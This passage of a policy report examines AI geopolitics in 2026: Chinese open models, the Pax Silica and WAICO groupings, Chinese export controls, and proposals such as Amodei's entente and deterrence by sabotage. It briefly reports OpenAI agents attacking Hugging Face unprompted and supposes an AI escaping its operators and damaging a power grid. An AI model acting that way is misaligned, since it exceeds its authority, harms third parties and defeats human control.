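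Counting tokens also exaggerates how much business Chinese developers have won. If Chinese models processed 60 percent of tokens, American models processed the rest, and the Chinese models cost 80 percent less per token, they would account for only 23 percent of spending. OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that they lean towards independent developers, and that Airbnb, a large company often named as a user of Chinese models, describes its use as limited. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), cover a wider range of American businesses. Among those that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July.

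All of these figures describe companies in the United States, not excluded states. They show that Chinese models are good enough and cheap enough for many commercial users, which makes it more plausible that foreign users could switch too. They do not show that foreign users did switch, or that fear of exclusion caused any of the switching. A better test would compare how much American firms and similar firms in Europe or Asia used Chinese models before and after 12 June. Both groups lost the same two models, but the foreign firms had more reason to worry about the next order, so any extra switching among them would roughly measure that worry.

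So far there are mainly predictions about how these states will respond. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies told The Korea Times that Japan would not reject the cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses. That would let Japan, a close American ally, save money on routine work while keeping American models for sensitive tasks.

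### What middle powers are building

The European Commission published its largest plan for technological independence nine days before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. The 3 June package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, as Nolan reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). One proposed law in the package is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

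The Commission has not said who will pay. Its plan would also reserve only about a tenth of public cloud contracts for suppliers that meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. If so, Europe's dependence on the United States has made that dependence harder to reduce.

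France's Mistral is the EU's best candidate for an independent AI developer. When the order came, it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. ByteDance's Malaysian project cost more than $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips, or about $70,000 for each chip and the equipment around it. At that price, the full $3.5 billion would buy Mistral about 50,000 chips. That is enough to train a good model, but American competitors will keep spending too.

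Britain's government is instead investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in AI hardware, which together is less than the cost of ByteDance's project. A minister told the House of Lords that the aim was to control parts of the supply chain "that no one else can do without", according to Hansard. This would give Britain a chokepoint of its own, so that a country that cut it off would also harm itself. In the same debate, the computer scientist Lionel Tarassenko argued for a national model, which he said the Alan Turing Institute could train for millions of pounds rather than billions. A model that cheap could serve hospitals or government offices, but it would not replace Mythos in cyber defence.

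Several middle powers could share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The partners would have to agree on whose researchers use the machines first. Other Europeans doubt that competing with the best American models is worthwhile. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models if the best American ones are only a few percentage points better. Some experts interviewed by The Decoder would rather secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy. But in June only a commitment from the US government could have helped, because Anthropic had to obey that government regardless of its contracts.

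Saudi Arabia hedges by combining a Chinese open model with Nvidia chips. The United Arab Emirates, another large buyer of American chips, has a similar aim. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that the country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive".

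### China considers limits of its own

Open Chinese models are a reliable substitute only while Chinese developers keep releasing them. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai limits on foreign access to the best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Chinese developers supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

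On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. Developers would need a licence to export the parameters and other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same threshold. By October no Chinese model was known to have reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
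- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten by some public measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use. This is so vague that officials could apply it to many models.

The draft is milder than it first appears because it exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. But exporters must already register covered transfers in advance, and future models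 are more likely to need a licence because Alibaba plans to build some with five to ten trillion parameters.

The ministry says foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). But a Chinese company can shut off an online service as quickly as Anthropic did. If officials often refused licences for open releases, foreign users would lose the main security advantage of Chinese models and keep only the lower price.

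### Independence or a change of supplier

How much independence a country gains depends on what it would still have after a cut-off.

| Arrangement | What a foreign government could stop | What the user would keep |
|---|---|---|
| American model used online | All use | Nothing |
| Chinese model used online | All use | Nothing |
| Chinese open model on the user's own Nvidia chips | New versions (China), new chips (United States) | The downloaded model and installed chips |
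| National model on the user's own Nvidia chips | New chips (United States) | The model, installed chips and the skill to improve it |

A country that switches from an American online service to a Chinese one still depends on a foreign supplier. Running a downloaded Chinese model is better, because neither government could shut it off overnight. But the model would gradually become outdated, and experts cited by Michigan Public say Chinese models are already six to twelve months behind American ones. That gap matters little for translating documents, but it matters a good deal for defending a power grid against attackers who use the latest systems.

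Local data centres help less than their supporters often suggest. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off, although it might give the country some leverage in negotiations. A national model helps more, because the country also keeps the people who built it. The council saw the June order as a chance to recruit some of the foreign developers at American companies. But every arrangement in the table that includes the user's own hardware depends on American chips, and Europe would need many years and most of its planned investment to change that.

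Britain's plan to make itself indispensable is cheaper, but the Netherlands shows its limits. Dutch users lost access in June 2026 along with everyone else, even though ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines and the AI Diffusion Rule had placed the Netherlands in its first tier.

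## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The American order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 applied even to partners in Pax Silica, including Britain, a founding member. Germany and the Netherlands still joined Pax Silica at a summit that month. On 16 July, 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier.

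Both groupings are looser than CoCom was. The United States and China restrict foreign access to chips, minerals and models through their own laws, and neither needs its partners' permission.

### What the members of Pax Silica promised

The US State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign. Taiwan, Canada and the EU had only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The founding signatories did not include the Netherlands, which makes the best chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes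 most of the best chips.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short list of beliefs and intentions. It covers the whole supply chain, from mining and energy through chips and data centres to the most advanced AI models. The signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", screen investment more carefully and act together against dumping. They also mention cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each member keeps its own export controls. They did not set up a secretariat or fund, or agree on a procedure for voting or expelling a member. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the declaration came with no licensing requirements either.

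The declaration commits its signatories to little, so it is easy to sign. When Kazakhstan joined on 25 June, its government counted 15 countries in Pax Silica. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and the EU also joined at the 2026 summit. The declaration had 25 signatories by August. Governments can also sign the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate and even less demanding text in which they declare a common purpose with the United States. It had 35 signatories by August, at least ten of them outside Pax Silica.

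At the launch, the State Department said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others" (LatestLY (2025)). The declaration does not name China or forbid trade with it. But its complaints about overcapacity and unfair dumping are ones Western governments usually make about Chinese industry, so Chinese officials had little doubt that the members meant China.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Jacob Helberg persuaded some of Pax Silica's members to go further. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines what they want to protect. They are fewer than half of Pax Silica's signatories, and none belongs to the EU. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported resistance to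 the plan in Europe. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The text, as Tulsa Today prints it, treats a technology used in AI supply chains as sensitive if acquiring it could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or if it would give them "undue economic leverage over the participants". A cheaper process for refining gallium might have no direct military use, but it would meet the economic test if it helped a hostile government corner the market. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the members want to limit China's industry as well as its military.

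The second definition covers critical infrastructure, including ports, energy systems, communications networks and the digital platforms that manage them. Hostile control of any of these counts as a danger, as does exposure of the data that passes through them. This could be awkward for members such as Greece, where the Chinese state company COSCO controls the port of Piraeus. Greece was not, however, among the ten that signed in San Francisco.

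Helberg told the Financial Times that the signatories had agreed to treat the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility, and the newspaper reported that they would draw up a joint list of what to protect. The declaration contains no such list, but it proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, uses of AI, supply chains, secure trading hubs and AI security. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

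If the groups produce a list and members write it into their licensing rules, Pax Silica will start to resemble CoCom, which also had no treaty. CoCom's members, however, met every week and could block one another's sales, and no other member of Pax Silica can block sales by the United States. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed, the United States issued a chip rule that put Singapore, a founding member, under the same licence requirement as Indonesia, which belongs to the Chinese organisation.

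### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to a report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would begin with technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. President Putin backed the idea in February 2026, but no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony in July.

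The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The total reached 38 by November.

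WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) describes its main functions as aligning technical standards, helping different countries' AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A draft of the agreement published in Kazakhstan limited cooperation to civilian purposes and cited narrowing the technology gap between countries as a reason for founding the organisation, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

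A state that signs a treaty of this kind is normally bound only once it has ratified or formally accepted the text. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two.

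| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Political declaration, December 2025 | Treaty, signed July 2026 |
| Signatories in November 2026 | 26 | 38 |
| Members include | United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany, India | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI | Standards, shared expertise, open-source software |
| Who may join | Countries the members trust | Any willing government |
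| Permanent staff or seat | None | Headquarters in Shanghai |
| What members can expect | Joint investments and an effort to give them access to AI technology | Training, joint research and a say on standards |

Pax Silica has less legal force than WAICO but more of the technology. Its members include the makers of the leading AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines. China can offer WAICO's other members cheap, capable models and help from its engineers. It is less able to offer them advanced chips because it does not have enough for its own companies.

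Most of the money on both sides does not go through either grouping. Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, but companies and individual governments decide what to spend. China has given official grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research group AidData reported in The Korea Times. WAICO has only 37 signatories besides China, so at least 40 of those countries received Chinese money without signing. A poor country does not need to join WAICO to get Chinese help, though signing may improve its chances.

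### Whether China was responding to exclusion

China proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal cannot have been a response to it. China may have been responding to the chip controls, which were then nearly three years old. In his 2025 speech, Li complained of a shortage of AI chips and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

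The idea also has an older source, the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The initiative opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of it, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi announced the initiative one day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese officials must have drafted it before they saw the new rule, but the first controls had already been in force for a year.

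WAICO does little to solve China's chip problem. The countries that could supply what China lacks most are the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and none has joined. If China had designed the organisation mainly to get around the controls, it would have needed to win over at least one of them. Three other explanations could account for why China founded WAICO and why so many governments signed.

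Balancing against a threat is an explanation that fits members such as Russia, Cuba and Iran well, since they are under heavy American sanctions, and also China, the main target of the chip controls. It fits Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam poorly because they trade extensively with the United States and have shown no wish to break with it. States that balance against a threat also usually pool military strength, but the draft agreement restricted WAICO to civilian work.

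China's bid for leadership explains more of the organization's design. China chose the location and acts as depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined. If members adopt standards that suit Chinese software, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. Other members also hope to benefit commercially. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to the news agency Interfax.

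China has founded a large international institution before, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It opened in 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out. China had long complained that its share of the votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund was too small for its economy. This was also a form of exclusion, but it limited China's say over rules rather than its access to goods. This precedent makes it more likely that China would have tried to lead an AI organisation even if it could have bought every chip it wanted.

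The third explanation is demand from poorer states. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined, while seven rich countries took part in all of them. The same year, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI skills. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to demand from the "Global South". His claim was self-serving, but these figures show that the demand existed. That demand does not explain why the new organisation should be in Shanghai when the UN was already setting up its own global dialogue on AI.

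So many governments probably signed because they wanted a say over AI, and China made the offer because it wanted to lead. The chip controls gave China a grievance that other governments could recognise, and may have led China to act sooner. WAICO is therefore only partly a counter-coalition. It offsets the American advantage in writing rules far more than the advantage in hardware.

Pax Silica fits the description of a response to exclusion at least as well. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said at the launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position as leverage. China had last extended its rare-earth controls two months before the summit. American governments were already worried about these supplies, and the Biden administration had formed a Minerals Security Partnership in 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Three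 elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) also notes that Pax Silica was not the first attempt of its kind. But China's controls made the danger much harder to ignore. The United States and China now each lead a group of states, and each can point to something the other has refused to sell.

### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Singapore

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), the country has large reserves of critical minerals and hopes to stop exporting them raw and make components for batteries and semiconductors at home. It also expects investment, technology transfer and access to computing power.

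Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The public could comment on the draft until 15 July, one day before the signing, so ministers had presumably already decided. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI, which was close to what his government had said in Washington. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia, according to the President of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

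Kazakhstan has a lot to lose on both sides. "We don't want this binary choice," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told The Korea Times. In 2026, Kazakhstan signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a cluster of data centres. It also borders China, and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the maximum for one project over several years and the second is one year's investment across the whole economy.

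Kazakhstan's ministry had predicted that joining WAICO would have no negative consequences, but American officials soon cast doubt on this by drafting a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters saw the draft, and The Straits Times reported on it. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that governments could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. They did not name China, but WAICO was the obvious target, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the United States would send it or whether officials might still change it.

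The draft would have ruled out membership in a competing project, but by October the State Department had publicly ruled out only "substantively engaging" in one. A government could argue that signing the WAICO agreement did not amount to substantive engagement. It could also put off ratification, as every signatory except China had done until at least early November. American officials have kept the right to decide what counts as substantive, so they can threaten a member without committing to expel it. Their predecessors used the Battle Act's threat to cut off aid in much the same way in the 1950s.

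The case for making countries choose is that a member of both groupings could pass sensitive information to China, and that "trusted" access means little if everyone has it. A US official quoted in the same article found it hard to see how a country could be trusted in one technology ecosystem while signing up to China's rival plan. The risk of leaks would matter more if Pax Silica members shared secrets, but so far they have shared mainly plans and investments.

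The counterargument is that the United States wanted Kazakhstan's minerals to depend less on China, and expelling Kazakhstan would leave more of those minerals to Chinese buyers. Loyalty also does not guarantee a reward, as Britain learned in June.

Indonesia faces the same choice, but as a founding signatory of WAICO. It has nickel and copper that both sides want. Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to belong to both groupings and "choose the best system". If the United States holds to its position, then to join Pax Silica, whose commitments are not enforceable, Indonesia may have to withdraw from WAICO, a treaty organisation, or stay inactive in it.

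Singapore would be the hardest case for the United States. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration and is getting an Anthropic office, but says it is considering joining WAICO. The United States could probably manage without Kazakhstan, but losing Singapore, with its port and data centres, would weaken the supply chains that Pax Silica is supposed to secure. But if the United States let Singapore belong to both, it could hardly refuse Kazakhstan or Indonesia.

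Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such states "swing countries". He thinks China courts them more warmly because it needs to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. Their bargaining power depends on that competition. It would shrink if the members of Pax Silica agreed on a strict common list of technologies to withhold, or if China began refusing export licences for its best models.

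### The Moon as an earlier example

The United States and China had already formed rival groupings in space. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. The ban is known as the Wolf Amendment, after Representative Frank Wolf, who was worried about espionage and human rights. Congress has renewed the ban in its annual spending laws ever since, with an exception for activities that officials certify as posing no risk of leaking technology.

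China had a strong reason to build its own space station because it had no part in the International Space Station, but it had been planning one for almost two decades before the ban. The Chinese government approved a plan for human spaceflight in 1992, with a space station as its final stage, and put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. It launched a small trial station five months after the ban passed and finished a permanent one in 2022.

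In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. Five months later China and Russia agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station. They had already agreed in 2019 to set up a joint data centre for lunar research, so the station may not have been a response to the Accords. The United States had also not shut Russia out. NASA had hoped Russia would contribute to a planned station in lunar orbit, but the head of the Russian space agency objected that the project was too American. Exclusion probably affected China's choice of partner more than its decision to go to the Moon.

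The Artemis Accords had about 60 signatories by the start of 2026, several times as many countries as the Chinese-Russian project, but in AI the Chinese grouping is larger. In both fields the larger group is the one that admits almost any country and asks little of its members, so the number of members is a poor measure of which side is stronger.

Some countries, including Thailand and Senegal, have joined both lunar groupings. Thailand signed up to the research station in April 2024 and to the Artemis Accords that December. The United States accepted these countries' signatures to the accords. Washington may be stricter about AI, because signing the accords does not give a country rocket technology, while a partner in Pax Silica may receive advanced chips or host data centres that contain them.

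The Wolf Amendment also binds only American agencies. France, Italy and the European Space Agency supplied instruments for Chang'e-6, the Chinese mission that brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. The United States has put much more pressure on its allies over chips than it did over lunar science, and its rules apply to many foreign products that contain American technology. China has therefore found it harder to replace American suppliers with European ones in AI than in space.

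### Talks between the two leading powers

The United States and China have continued to discuss AI safety with each other while recruiting members for their groupings. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The channel was not operating by mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

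Warnings between governments about AI accidents are meant to stop an accident from turning into a security crisis. Suppose an AI system run by an American company escaped its operators' control and damaged a Chinese power network. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt warning from the US government would give them a reason to wait, if they believed it.

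Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two governments would work on such warnings and on ways to share methods for testing advanced AI. Warnings are easier to agree on, because a government can report an accident without handing over any technology. Test methods are more sensitive, since a good test for whether a model can attack computer networks may also show a rival what to train its own models to do.

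The San Francisco Declaration did not stop these preparations. Asked about it the day after the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" but said the two governments were still in contact about the leaders' meeting. There is a Cold War precedent for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency direct line between their leaders in 1963, and the CoCom embargo continued for another three decades.

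The channel would connect only Washington and Beijing. An AI accident could affect networks in Kazakhstan, Singapore and the other members of the two groupings just as badly, but these countries would have to rely on one of the two powers to pass on a warning.

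## Proposals for a leading AI coalition and their plans for outsiders

Pax Silica's declaration says little about states that do not sign it. Since 2024, several writers have proposed stronger coalitions for a time when AI may determine which countries are rich and secure, and these proposals include plans for outsiders. Some would offer outsiders benefits for joining, much as the nuclear bargain offered civil technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, while others rely on denial or threats.

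### The entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would combine the threat of military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported it and its promotion of democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world" (quoted in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars*, 2024). To take it, they would have to give up competing with the democracies.

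Amodei gave more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile AI. They would also align their approval of medicines so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so admission would depend partly on how a government treats its own people.

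Anthropic would benefit from parts of this plan because chip restrictions hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose main purpose is to prevent AI catastrophes. Its members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and working together to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

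Under O'Keefe's proposal, the states that gained most from AI would have to contribute to the others. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, because many poorer states think earlier schemes, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave them less than promised.

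Under O'Keefe's proposal, non-members would lose access to AI chips and large amounts of cloud computing. At first it might look like a new CoCom, but O'Keefe suggests that members could later adopt procedures to restrain the most powerful among them. International experts would inspect members' compliance, members would review one another, and a state that broke the rules could be expelled. Most states willing to follow the rules could join, and O'Keefe leaves open whether they must be democracies.

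The plan works best if private companies build the leading models and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own models for military use would be regulating itself. O'Keefe also accepts that if China learned to make its own advanced chips, the coalition would be much weaker unless it admitted China.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think such projects are so easy to sabotage that the threat already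 restrains the AI superpowers. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

The threat of sabotage gives a powerful outsider such as China something close to a veto over a bloc's most ambitious project, but it gives no leverage to Kazakhstan or Indonesia, which could not carry it out. It also poses a problem for the entente, since rivals might decide to sabotage a coalition that seeks lasting military superiority through AI.

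*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, partly because it would slow both sides down, but identifies several weaknesses. Sabotage would probably only delay AI development, and it could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise a bid for dominance. This may be difficult because AI often improves in small steps, and a project to dominate the world may look from outside much like work on the next commercial model.

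### Winning and keeping a lead

The entente works only if the democracies can win a clear lead, keep it long enough, and turn it into an offer that outsiders would believe and accept.

The evidence for an American lead over China is strongest in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at about nine to one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Anthropic argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that the main task is therefore to avoid squandering the advantage.

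Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If five American companies each held a fifth of the American total, each would have 1.8 times as much as a pooled Chinese project by Parrack's ratio, but only the same amount by the other ratio.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead in AI would be worth. A country with slightly better models might still be weaker in manufacturing, energy, minerals or engineers. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind, so the coalition would still have to build the lead Amodei describes.

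Amodei thinks the lead could grow mainly because each generation of AI can help design the next. If so, a small advantage might become impossible to overtake. But followers benefit from the leader's work too. They can copy its models' answers, adopt methods it has already shown to work, and read its researchers' publications. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

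American companies could delay their releases to make it harder for Chinese companies to use those models to catch up. If access to the released models saves Chinese companies six months, holding new models back for six months would roughly cancel that gain. This assumes the American companies can keep the unreleased models from being stolen.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that China will develop its own chip industry whether or not others sell it chips. He expects this to take many years, and powerful AI to arrive sooner. The coalition would then have only those years to reach a settlement or pull permanently ahead.

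### The race as the danger

Tegmark objects that both sides would lose if either built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He calls the race to build it a "suicide race" because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks the coalition virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that the United States and China will both neglect safety to win.

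As an alternative, Tegmark proposes that countries pursue "tool AI", systems people can control and use for particular purposes, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and would not allow AGI until its developers could give numerical safety guarantees. Governments could begin without trusting one another. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China had both adopted standards, they would press all other countries to follow. Most countries would again be under an order imposed by two superpowers, but they could still use most of what AI can do.

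Amodei replied in January 2026 that a halt could not work, because if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue and nobody could make them comply. He proposed denying those states chips for a few years to give democracies a "buffer" in which to develop AI more carefully.

By September, Amodei was calling on AI companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, he argued, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states if they could verify it. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

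This is a large move towards Tegmark's position, since the 2024 plan called for scaling quickly. But Amodei still wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also backed continued chip restrictions on China and measures against copying American models, according to the Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

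A moderate slowdown may reduce that lead by less than it seems. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power used for the previous one. If each step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

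The remaining disagreement is largely about whether losing control of AGI or a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship is the greater danger. Someone who thinks humans would almost certainly lose control of AGI should not want any country to build it first, while someone more afraid of dictatorship may accept some risk of losing control to stay ahead. Tegmark's warning about control looks stronger after the July attack. His claim that the entente would make China race is harder to judge, because China might well race anyway.

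### Whether outsiders would accept the offer

A state that has no hope of building the best models gives up little by joining the coalition, but China would have to abandon a serious attempt to catch up. Early Chinese reactions were hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the proposed coordination among American AI companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

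State newspapers would probably have attacked any plan that restricted China, but Chinese leaders have a more specific reason to refuse this one. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Corr (2025) supports the entente in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, and expects its benefits to secure peace first, and AI then to defeat censorship and help the Chinese people win democratic reforms. A leader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that accepting the plan would mean losing power, which better medicines and faster growth would not make up for.

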